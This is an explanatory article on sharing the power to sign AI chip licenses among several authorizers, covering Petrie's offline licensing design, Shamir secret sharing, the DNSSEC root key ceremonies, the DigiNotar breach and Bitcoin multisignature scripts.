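# Threshold signatures, multisignatures and reconstructed shared keys for authorizing AI chip licenses

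## Chip licenses and why one signing key is a risk

A chip license is a digitally signed message that lets an AI chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops computing until its owner supplies another. Two policy reports from January 2024, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and the other by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, proposed the idea under the name "offline licensing". It is offline because the chip checks the license without contacting the regulator. Smuggled or stolen chips would soon become useless, and a government that learned of a dangerous AI system could stop its training by declining to renew the chips' licenses.

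Whoever can sign licenses then controls the chips. If one private key does all the signing, a single thief or corrupt official can free the chips from control, and a single government can switch them off. Several designers have therefore proposed that a license be valid only if multiple parties agree to it. The cryptographic methods for arranging this differ in how exposed the key is, whether anyone can prove afterwards who agreed, how much work chips and signers must do, and how easily a party can join or leave.

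### Keys, hashes and signatures

A digital signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a private key *sk*, which its holder keeps secret, and a matching public key *pk*, which anyone may have. Signing takes the private key and a message *M* and produces a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *M*). Verification, written Verify(*pk*, *M*, σ), takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns "valid" or "invalid". Calculating the private key from the public key would take today's computers impossibly long. So would producing a valid signature on a new message without the private key, even for someone with millions of earlier signatures.

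Signing procedures usually work on a hash of the message, a short fingerprint of fixed length (often 256 bits) that a public function computes from a text of any size. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A chip owner can therefore read and copy a license, but any change to it, such as an extra zero on the allowance, makes the signature invalid.

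A valid signature shows that someone used the private key to sign exactly this message, but not who used it or whether they were authorized to.

### What a license contains and how a chip checks it

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing that a chip maker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. The license is a small file with three fields and a signature. The device ID names the one chip that may use the license. The license ID is a number that increases with each new license. The allowance is the number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, that the chip may run. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

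When the chip starts, and again whenever an allowance runs out, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its own permanent memory for a license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own.
3. It checks that the license ID is higher than that of any license it has used before.
4. It checks that the allowance is reasonable, which rules out a negative number, for instance.
5. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which the chip maker has placed in the firmware.
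6. If the license passes, the chip records the license ID as used, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally. If there is no valid license, it reports this and refuses all computation.

The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The third step is difficult because the chip has to record which licenses it has used, and an owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory. Petrie would prefer one-way fuses, bits that a chip can set but never reset, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per license and one license a week, a hundred fuses would last less than two years, so each license would have to cover a longer period. A chip without suitable memory could instead send out a fresh random number, called a chip challenge, each time it starts, and accept only a license that contains that number. The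 chip would not need to record old licenses, but someone would have to sign a new one whenever a chip restarts, which would keep the signing key in constant use. With ordinary licenses, a regulator can sign in batches and lock the key away in between.

Nvidia's documentation for the H100, its leading AI chip at the time, describes firmware verification and protection against reinstalling old versions. Petrie inferred that the H100 already had the main security features the design needs, and estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. An attacker with expensive equipment could still tamper with an individual chip's meter. Petrie accepts this because attacks matter most when someone can repeat them cheaply on thousands of chips.

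### What a stolen or misused key does

Stealing the regulator's private key is an attack of that cheap, repeatable kind. A chip owner who has the key can write licenses that pass every check, with the right device ID, the next unused license ID and an allowance of any plausible size. The chip cannot distinguish these licenses from genuine ones because their signatures are valid. The regulator has no record of them either, because the chip works offline. Petrie suggests that owners should send signed reports of license use before they get more licenses, but an owner who can forge licenses has no reason to apply for more.

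Someone other than the chip owner could steal the key, and people who already have access could misuse it without any theft. An official could sell licenses, or a government could quietly issue them to its own military. The sole key holder could also misuse its position by refusing to sign, and every chip would then halt when its last allowance ran out. A fire that accidentally destroyed the only copy of the key would have the same effect.

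Petrie's remedy for a leaked key is to require several different regulators to sign each license, or some fraction of the approved regulators, such as two thirds. Petrie adds that the choice is not purely technical, as it depends on which organizations have responsibility for AI chips. How the signatures should combine, the design leaves open. (The chip maker's firmware signing key needs similar protection, since whoever holds it can make firmware that skips the license checks altogether.)

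Petrie's two suggestions differ in how well they protect against forgery and shutdown. An authorizer is any party whose agreement counts, and under an *m*-of-*n* rule, any *m* of the *n* authorizers can approve a license. Forging a license takes *m* stolen keys or corrupt authorizers, while blocking one takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals or losses. If six regulators must all sign, a forger needs six keys, but one refusal stops every chip. If two thirds suffice, which is 4-of-6, a forger needs four keys, and it takes three refusals to block a license. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed set of authorizers, any gain in protection against forgery brings an equal loss in protection against a shutdown.

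### Where the idea of shared control came from

Worry about remote off switches is older than AI chips. In 2010 Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, examined Britain's plan to replace 47 million utility meters with ones that suppliers could turn off remotely. The energy companies wanted the switch so that they could move non-paying customers to prepayment without going to court, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post announcing the paper on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Anderson and Fuloria saw a new strategic vulnerability in the combination of off commands, meter software and the keys that authenticate both. An attacker who previously had to reach well-defended power stations might now cut off a country's homes through their meters. The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn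 boffins* (2010) reported that they recommended shared control of the switch and a local override.

The damage from such an attack depends partly on how long recovery takes. In *Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey, Anderson and Fuloria expected that contractors might spend a year or more visiting every house to replace meters or their keys, while the government let any competent person short-circuit the disabled meters. They also pointed out that an attacker might not need the command keys, because faults in software updates, tariff settings or billing could work as well. Sharing a key among several parties does not prevent attacks through those faults. In *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*, a response to a British government consultation, Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett argued that a centralized system would be much more vulnerable to misuse of remote disconnection than a distributed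 one.

The meter is an imperfect model for the chip because their defaults are opposite. A meter supplies power until it receives a command to stop, so a forged message causes a blackout. A licensed chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so a forged message keeps it running and a missing one shuts it down. Requiring many signatures protects meters against both theft and sabotage. It also protects chips against theft, but it makes sabotage easier, since an attacker can shut a chip down by keeping a few authorizers from signing.

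In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of shared control to AI chips, and cited the 2010 meter paper on the dangers of remote disabling. They described a "start switch" for large training runs, with which chips would begin work only after several parties had all cryptographically signed the workload. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that they say requires several authorized people to open. In this proposal the parties sign a particular training run, whereas in Petrie's they sign a license for running time, which need not specify what the chip computes. Signing a particular run requires the parties to know something about it, and that information may be a commercial secret.

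Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it. They were also unsure whether it would spread or concentrate power, because it would prevent any single actor from starting a dangerous training run but let every party with a veto block any run, including useful ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, deliberately accepted that veto in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, if liability rules proved too weak. Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that needs three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. This is 3-of-3 in the notation above, so any one body could pause all of the hardware by refusing to sign.

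The signatures in Buterin's scheme are not tied to particular devices, so three signatures a week would serve every chip on Earth, and nobody could keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. Buterin sees this as a safeguard against exemptions for militaries and other favored users. Petrie's licenses are designed to be selective, so a regulator can renew licenses for a hospital's chips and refuse them for a smuggler's. This requires a separate license for every chip, which makes the amount of work involved in signing a serious concern. Petrie's later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which moves the license check from firmware into thousands of small circuits on the chip, also mentions the option of requiring cryptographic consent from several parties.

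By August 2026, work on much more elaborate decision procedures had also taken up the question of who holds the key. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a system in which people affected by an AI agent pledge money for or against letting it run. A formula weighs the number of backers more heavily than their wealth, and a favorable outcome produces a signed license with a compute budget and an expiry date. Whoever holds the signing key that the chip trusts is, in the paper's words, "the governance authority". A key holder could ignore the vote and sign a license anyway, and the chip would run. The paper therefore lists custody of the key, whether by a regulator, an escrow agent or a threshold of stakeholder representatives, among the system's basic trust assumptions rather than as an implementation detail.

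### What exists at the end of 2026

Nobody has built shared control of AI chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty proposed mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs, which has no prototype, was rated speculative. Ansari's open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one does not respond and how much delay their approval would add.

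Licensing controlled by a single authority is closer to deployment than licensing with shared control. Ansari's survey rates licensing that builds on the security features of existing commercial chips as near-term, but a version that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips still needs research and development. So do on-chip meters and hardware off-switches. The H100, for example, already counts its own operations, but its makers meant those counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disabling political, because many states will not accept a single point from which someone else can turn off their chips. Proposals to spread that power over several jurisdictions exist only as concepts.

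The checks now reaching customers concern location. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in monitoring tool. Nvidia says the tool contains no remote "kill switch", according to a news item on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that Nvidia would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency.

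American legislation is at a similar stage. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as inspections or location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported in November that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense act, with a final text due in December. Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the tracking measures feasible, though the industry's trade association had publicly doubted it. That assessment doesn't address how well a license check would hold up.

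### Three ways to share the power to sign

Suppose that five authorizers, A, B, C, D and E, license one million chips, and that any three of them suffice. Each license names one chip, as in Petrie's design, so a full round of renewals takes a million licenses. Any group large enough to issue a license is a quorum. There are ten possible trios, and no pair can act alone. Two authorizers can lose their keys or refuse to sign without stopping the chips; three can stop them all. When A, B and D agree to license a chip, they could do it in any of these ways:

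- **Reconstructed key.** A, B and D each hold a share, a piece of one private key that alone reveals nothing about it, and they bring their shares together in one machine, which rebuilds the key and signs.
- **Signature list.** A, B and D each sign the license with a private key of their own, and the chip checks the three signatures separately against a stored list of the five authorizers' public keys.
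- **Threshold signature.** A, B and D each compute with their own share and combine the results into one signature, using a scheme such as FROST or BLS, so that the whole private key does not exist in one place while they sign.

In policy papers, "multisignature" control usually means the signature list. With a reconstructed key or a threshold signature, the chip can run Petrie's check unchanged, with one public key and one signature per license. But a reconstructed key exists whole while the machine is signing, and anyone who copies it during that time can license all one million chips without A, B or D.

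## Splitting one signing key and rebuilding it to sign

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method for splitting and rebuilding a key. His paper, *How to Share a Secret*, shows how to divide a secret into *n* shares so that any *m* of them restore it and fewer than *m* reveal nothing about it.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir started from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to padlock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even the 3-of-5 rule for authorizers A to E would take ten locks, with six keys per authorizer.

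Shamir used a curve instead. Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *m* points determine one polynomial of degree *m* − 1. For a 3-of-5 rule, the key is the height of a parabola at *x* = 0, and each of the five authorizers gets its height at a different nonzero *x*. Any three authorizers can combine their points to work out the parabola and find the key.

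The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing every result by that prime and keeping only the remainder. Real keys need a very large prime, often about 256 bits long, but 17 is enough for an example. Let the key be 7. Whoever splits it picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, to complete the polynomial:

*q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² (mod 17)

A's share is *q*(1) = 15. B's is *q*(2) = 33, which leaves 16. C, D and E get 10, 14 and 11.

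To rebuild the key, a machine multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. The weights depend only on who takes part. The weight for authorizer *i* is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the numbers *j* of the other participants. For A, B and C the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 45 − 48 + 10 = 7. For A, B and D they are 8/3, −2 and 1/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The weights become 14, −2 and 6, and the sum is 210 − 32 + 84 = 262, which is again 7 modulo 17.

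Now suppose A and B try to find the key by themselves. From their shares, they can calculate that the key is C's share minus 3. But C's share could be any of the 17 possible numbers, and each would give a different key. If it were 11, the key would be 8, and the parabola 8 + 10*x* + 14*x*² would fit A's and B's shares. Since the other two numbers in the polynomial were random, all 17 keys are equally likely. A thief with two shares therefore can't rule out any key, however powerful the thief's computer. Signatures offer weaker protection, since they are secure only because forging one would take too long.

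### Where the whole key exists

The shares protect a key only while nobody is using it. In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a draft report for the US standards institute NIST, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018) pointed out that conventional signing procedures need the whole key as input, so someone has to rebuild it before signing. The table shows the process for one license.

| Step | Does the whole key exist? | Where a copy could remain |
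|---|---|---|
| A dealer creates the key pair, splits the private key among A to E and gives the public key to the chip maker | Yes, in the dealer's machine | The dealer's memory, disks and backups |
| The authorizers store their shares | No, unless the dealer kept a copy | |
| A, B and D agree to license a chip and send their shares to a signing machine | In effect, once the third share arrives | Saved copies of the three shares |
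| The machine rebuilds the key and signs the license | Yes, in working memory | Memory, crash reports, backups of the running system |
| The machine deletes the key and the shares | Only if a copy survived | Any of the places above |
| The chip checks the signature | No, the chip needs only the public key | |

The dealer is whoever creates and splits the key. The trusted-dealer problem is that a dishonest dealer can keep a copy and issue licenses for years without the authorizers seeing anything unusual. Authorizers can avoid this with distributed key generation, a protocol that gives them shares of a new key that nobody has ever held whole, but they still rebuild the whole key when they first sign with it.

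A signing machine that follows the protocol can also leak the key. Brandão and colleagues list software and processor flaws, such as Heartbleed, Spectre and Meltdown, that let attackers read private memory. In a cold-boot attack, someone removes a computer's memory chips and recovers keys from them seconds or even minutes later.

The more licenses there are to sign, the longer the key is exposed. For a million chips, the authorizers could combine their shares a million times, or leave the key assembled while the machine signs the whole batch. Chip challenges make the exposure worse because they keep the key in constant use. A calculation in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes a million chips with a thousand security circuits each, and two licenses a day for every circuit. That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

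### Why the quorum controls only the first use

The case for calling a reconstructed key a single point of failure has four premises:

1. A chip accepts any license with a valid signature. It cannot check whether a quorum agreed.
2. Anyone with the private key can produce a valid signature on any license, without the shares.
3. Once three shares have arrived, whoever controls the signing machine can obtain the private key.
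4. The authorizers cannot take back a copy. They can withhold their shares next time, but someone with a copy no longer needs them.

A, B and D therefore decide only whether the key is used for the first time. After that, whoever controls the machine can sign without limit. This could be an administrator, an intruder or the government of the country where the machine is located. Even if all five authorizers wanted to stop the chips, someone with a copy of the key could keep them running until the chip maker installed a new public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from each stolen key to one batch.

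The first two premises describe how Petrie's license check and digital signatures work, so they are hard to dispute. Defenders of the arrangement have to show that whoever controls the machine can't get the key, or that no copy survives. They can point to erasure, air gaps, witnesses and hardware security modules.

### Erasure, air gaps and witnesses

Shamir proposed erasing the rebuilt key after use. In his example, a company signs its checks digitally and gives each executive a magnetic card with one share of the key. A signing device reads any three cards, makes a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it. Shamir reasoned that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secrets. This is true while the device is idle, but it still needs protection against tampering, because someone who altered it to save the shares it reads would have the key after the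 next check.

Erasing the rebuilt key shortens the time in which a thief can steal it, but people still have to trust that nobody copied it first. They can't confirm this from the licenses. A signature easily proves that a message was signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses signed updates for AI chips, warns that proving a message was *not* signed would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device containing the private key. If someone may have copied the key, nobody can be sure they have a complete list of those devices.

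An air-gapped signing machine has no network connection, so attackers elsewhere can't log in to it and stolen data can't leave over the internet. The authorizers still have to trust the machine's maker, its software and everyone who carries files in and out. The licenses also have to leave the room, and they can leak the key. Many signature schemes, including the one that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes, use a new secret random number, called a nonce, for each signature. Anyone who knows the nonce can calculate the private key from the signature. A tampered machine could use nonces that an accomplice can predict, and the accomplice could then calculate the key from a single license that looks normal.

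Witnesses make it harder for an operator to swap equipment, pocket a storage device or sign an extra file, but they can't see what happens inside a processor. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the administrator has a laptop calculate the hash of the programs about to run and reads it aloud, four digits at a time, for a witness to write down. This would expose a swapped program. But if someone had tampered with the laptop, it could display the expected digits and run a different program.

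### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small computer that signs what a connected computer sends it, with firmware designed not to release the private key. *Strong Federations* (2016), a design for blockchains run by groups of organizations, recommends keeping signing keys on separate hardware because a flaw in a server's network software could expose any key stored there. Modules also react to signs of tampering, such as sudden heating or cooling, but the same paper notes that an attacker with an unlimited supply of sample devices will eventually defeat any such measure.

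A module is the strongest objection to the premise that whoever controls the machine has the key. If the shares enter the module encrypted and it rebuilds the key internally, an administrator of the connected computer never sees the key, but may still be able to get licenses signed without seeing it.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. It kept its signing keys in a module in a highly secured room, and staff activated them with smartcards. In July 2011 an intruder reached the servers that used the module. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report on the investigation, identified at least 531 rogue certificates. Attackers used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. The intruder did not have to extract any keys. According to their logs,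 the servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which meant that keys were active in the module and potentially open to abuse. DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had used the smartcards, and someone had tampered with the server logs. Nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, so all those from the affected authorities had to be revoked. An authority that licensed chips this way and suffered the same attack would have to replace the public key in every chip.

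People also have to trust the module's maker, who could have left a backdoor or a weak random number generator in it. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) proposes building such devices from several untrusted chips that each have a private key and sign jointly, instead of keeping one key in one place.

Many systems described as having *m*-of-*n* control keep the signing key whole inside a module, which *m* cardholders unlock. The cards contain credentials for using the key, not pieces of it. A thief who steals the module and defeats its protections may not need the cardholders to sign. A thief who steals an idle machine of the kind Shamir described gets no key, because the machine doesn't contain one.

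Cardholders usually unlock a module for a whole session, and it then signs anything sent to it. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the module checks the approvers' own signatures before releasing a signature made with its master key. An intruder on the connected computer could not get a license signed without those approvals. The scheme would still depend on one piece of hardware and its firmware, because the module holds the whole key.

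### The DNSSEC root key

The best-documented example of a key under group control is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. An extension called DNSSEC signs DNS records so that software can detect forgeries, and the chain of signatures starts from this one RSA key. Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, operates the key in secure facilities in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

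The root key is whole and stays inside hardware security modules, and it leaves them only in encrypted form, for backup and transport. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the part of ICANN that manages the root, sets two quorums:

- **To sign:** three of seven Crypto Officers must activate the module, and enough of them must stay in the room for as long as it is active.
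- **To recover from a disaster:** five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders must combine their shares. These shares rebuild a second key, which decrypts the backups of the root key.

The officers and the holders of recovery shares all come from outside ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. It would take five absent officers to block signing, but only three lost shares to block recovery. Only the recovery procedure, which the operator should rarely need, uses Shamir-style secret sharing.

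The operator signs at ceremonies, usually one per quarter. Verisign prepares the request a month or two ahead and divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). At the ceremony, an administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room, and two controllers open the safes. Three officers then unlock deposit boxes with metal keys, take out their credentials and insert them into the module one at a time. At the most recent ceremony, in Culpeper on November 12, 2026, the operator signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system, so outsiders can check much of what happened.

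The officers take their metal keys home, but the credentials stay in the operator's safe. IANA's published policy also sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. The three-of-seven rule therefore depends on locks, cameras and witnesses to stop the operator from signing alone. If the officers kept shares of the key in different countries, signing alone would be mathematically impossible.

ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) estimates that if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a full set of dishonest people is below one in a million. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270, so the rest of the protection comes from the other roles, which the operator fills. The estimate also treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful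 for chip authorizers because allied governments could act together.

If the operator loses track of a backup while moving a new key between sites, its policy is to treat the key as compromised and never use it. The operator must destroy a retired key at the next ceremony at each site. It also planned to destroy two old modules at the August 2026 ceremony in El Segundo, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of their destruction. Such a certificate proves that a particular device is gone, but the operator needs years of records to support the claim that no other copy of a key exists.

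Dependence on a supplier has also caused trouble. ICANN abandoned a root key created in 2023 because its hardware security module had reached the end of its life, according to a timeline in slides hosted by NOG.FI, a network operators' group.

Ceremonies work for the root key because it signs a few public messages that everyone can prepare for. They could not handle a million licenses for individual chips, let alone two billion a day. A licensing authority could copy the root's two-level structure, in which the ceremony key only approves a working key that does the daily signing. But whoever had the working key could then license every chip for that quarter without the quorum seeing any of the licenses. Petrie's chips also count clock cycles, not dates, so they would need some other way to recognize an expired working key.

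### Catching a false share

Shamir's original method cannot detect a wrong share. If D submits 13 when the true share is 14, the machine rebuilds the key as 1 instead of 7. Chips reject the resulting license, and nobody can tell whether A, B or D submitted a wrong share or the dealer handed out inconsistent shares.

Verifiable secret sharing solves this. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the dealer also publishes a disguised form of each number in the polynomial. In the example, each number can be disguised as a power of 8 modulo 103, because those powers repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8⁷ = 72, 8³ = 100 and 8⁵ = 14. B, whose share is 16, calculates 8¹⁶ = 13 and compares it with 72 × 100² × 14⁴, which is also 13 modulo 103. The two match because the exponents in the product add up to 7 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 33, which is 16 modulo 17. If the dealer had sent B 12 instead, B would have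 calculated 8¹² = 81 and known that something was wrong. The signing machine can test incoming shares the same way and identify whoever submitted a false one.

Anyone could find the key in this example by trying every exponent, but with numbers as large as those used in practice, finding it is as hard as calculating a private key from its public key. The checks don't stop whoever controls the signing machine from copying the key once the machine has rebuilt it from genuine shares.

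### Where splitting a key works well

Splitting and rebuilding the key works with any signature algorithm, because Shamir's method treats the key as a number, regardless of how it signs. The chip can use Petrie's original check, which is the minimum that any form of licensing needs. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* points out that any off-the-shelf hardware module can sign with a whole key, but these modules can't compute the partial signatures that threshold signing requires.

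Splitting the key also helps with backup. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the authorizing keys in different places, but each extra copy normally gives thieves another target. With 3-of-5 sharing, the key survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key.

The argument about first use is also weaker for a backup, because the shares are combined only after a disaster, if at all. An authorizer could split a backup of its own private key among its offices and still sign every license with the original, without rebuilding a key each time.

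## Separate signatures that the chip counts

If each authorizer signs with its own private key, nobody has to rebuild a key, but the chip has to count several signatures on each license. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives short pseudocode for counting them. It belongs to a larger proposal, set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), to seal a small, auditable processor in with each AI chip to enforce rules on the chip's use. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules, and one possible rule is that certain computations need an unexpired license. The pseudocode decides whether the processor accepts new firmware, but it needs few changes to handle licenses.

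### The counting procedure

The procedure needs the firmware file, a list of signatures with a name attached to each, a signer table with every authorizer's public key, and the threshold *m*. It has six steps:

1. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of the file.
2. Start an empty set for the names of authorizers with valid signatures.
3. Take the next signature on the list. If its name is not in the signer table, skip it.
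4. If its name is already in the set, skip it.
5. Otherwise, verify the signature against the hash with that authorizer's public key. If it is valid, add the name to the set.
6. Accept the file as soon as the set contains *m* names. If the list runs out first, reject the file.

In symbols, the chip accepts a message *M* if, for at least *m* different authorizers *i* in its table, the list contains a signature σ such that Verify(*pkᵢ*, *H*(*M*), σ) returns "valid", where *H*(*M*) is the hash of *M*.

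The chip adds a name to the set only after verifying its signature. If someone puts an invalid signature under C's name at the top of the list, the chip discards it and still counts C's valid signature further down.

Here are three runs under the 3-of-5 rule, with one license for chip 1 and another for chip 2. In each run, the owner submits the license for chip 1.

| Signatures on the list | Count after each signature | Result |
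|---|---|---|
| A, C and E, all on the license for chip 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Accepted |
| A, A again and C, all on the license for chip 1 | 1, 1, 2 | Rejected |
| A and C on the license for chip 1, E on the license for chip 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Rejected |

In the second run, the chip skips A's second signature because it has already counted one under A's name. Comparing signatures would not be enough to catch the repeat, because many signature algorithms mix in a random number, which lets A produce any number of different valid signatures on the same license.

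In the third run, E's signature is genuine, but E signed a different hash, so the signature fails against the hash of chip 1's license. The same thing happens if the authorizers agree on the terms but write them differently, for example if A and C write the allowance as 1000000000000000 and E writes it as 1e15. The authorizers therefore have to agree on the exact text before anyone signs.

### From firmware updates to licenses

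Petrie's license check needs to change only in its fifth step, where the chip would run the counting procedure instead of verifying one signature. But licenses are more demanding than firmware updates. One firmware file can serve every chip of a model, while each license names one chip, so A, C and E must each sign a million licenses to renew a million chips. A chip that wrongly rejects its licenses also stops working, whereas one that wrongly rejects an update keeps running its old firmware.

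Licenses can also force owners to install updates. In *Technical Options*, each license sets a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware won't run. If licenses last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses would shorten that delay but give operators more work. Operators could reduce this work with data diodes, links that carry licenses into a secure facility and let no data out.

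A signature protects every field in a license, but it can't protect a field that isn't there. A license needs at least these fields:

| Field | What an owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Type of message | Pass off signatures on some other document as agreement to a license |
| Device ID | Use one chip's license on every chip |
| License ID or chip challenge | Use the same license repeatedly |
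| Allowance | Run the chip for any amount of work |
| Expiry date | Stockpile licenses and use them years later |
| Version of the signer table | Use old signatures under a newer rule that needs fewer |

The last field matters when the signing rule changes. Suppose A and C sign a license, but it lacks the third signature it needs to be valid. A year later, the authorizers switch to a 2-of-5 rule. The owner could then use the old license with its two signatures, unless it names the old signer table, in which case the chip rejects it. However, a new table also cancels genuine licenses that owners have not yet used, unless the chip accepts the previous version for a while.

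Uptane, a standard for software updates in vehicles, has similar requirements. Every signed file must state its type, version and expiry date, and the file that assigns software must identify the component that should install it. Even a message that there is nothing to install must name the vehicle, because an attacker could otherwise replay it to a different vehicle.

An expiry date requires a clock that the chip can trust. Petrie's chips count cycles instead, and *Technical Options* warns that an owner could secretly leave such a chip idle to save up running time. But a clock is another target for attackers. Uptane's deployment guidance describes how someone who steals a time server's key could set clocks far ahead, making every genuine file appear expired. An attacker could shut down AI chips this way without stealing any authorizer's key.

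The chip needs a signer table in place of the single public key. The table lists each authorizer's name, public key and signature algorithm, along with the threshold and a version number. The chip still stores its device ID, its remaining allowance, and the last license ID or chip challenge, as in Petrie's check. If licenses have expiry dates, it must also track the time.

None of this is secret. But an owner who could replace B's public key in the table could vote as B, so the chip has to protect the table from changes as carefully as it protects its firmware.

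### Signing without a joint protocol

The authorizers don't need to be online together or exchange messages while signing. Once someone has drafted the license, A can sign it on Monday, C on Wednesday and E a week later, and the owner can collect the signatures in any order. If E is unavailable, the owner can ask B or D, and A and C don't have to sign again. Chip challenges limit how far apart the authorizers can sign, because all three signatures have to arrive before the chip restarts and sends out a new number.

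Each authorizer can also choose its own hardware and algorithm. The Update Framework, a design for protecting software updates, labels every public key with its signature algorithm, and its reference software supports RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519. If A and B use RSA, C and D use Ed25519, and E uses ECDSA, someone who learned to forge Ed25519 signatures would control two votes, one short of the threshold. Every chip would have to support all three algorithms. The authorizers would still depend on one hash function, because in the pseudocode they all sign the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who could create two licenses with the same hash could copy all the signatures from one to the other.

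No machine ever holds a key that can authorize a license by itself. The DigiNotar intruder had to break into only one company. Here, an intruder who took over A's signing machine could sign any number of licenses as A, but chips would reject them unless two other authorizers also signed.

This protection depends on keeping the keys apart. Uptane's guidance allows keys to be stored in a hardware security module or even on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, as long as a thief who gets one key does not get the others. According to the guidance, using several keys has no benefit on a server that signs automatically, because an attacker who takes over the server can use them all. Five regulators could have the same problem if they ran their signing software on one cloud company's servers, or if they automatically signed whatever a single office drafted.

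### Multisignature scripts in Bitcoin

Bitcoin has used signature lists for more than a decade. Each payment includes a short script that sets the conditions for spending the money next, and the script can list *n* public keys and require signatures from *m* of them. *M-of-N Standard Transactions* (Andresen, 2011) proposed making such scripts a standard type of payment, limited to three keys, and Bitcoin adopted the proposal. One intended use was a 2-of-2 wallet, which needs one signature from the owner's possibly infected computer and one from a separate protection service.

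Another use was escrow, with a 2-of-3 rule for a buyer, a seller and an agent. After delivering the goods, the seller signs a payment to themselves and asks the buyer to sign it too. If they disagree, the agent can settle the dispute by signing with one of them. As with a license, the parties can sign at different times. The main difference is that each Bitcoin payment carries its own list of keys, while a chip would use one signer table for all its licenses.

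Bitcoin's developers knew that two people could also sign jointly. In an August 2011 email in the thread *New standard transaction types*, Andresen mentioned a scheme for splitting a private key between two people so that neither ever knows all of it. In the same email, he called multisignature transactions the fastest path to very secure wallets.

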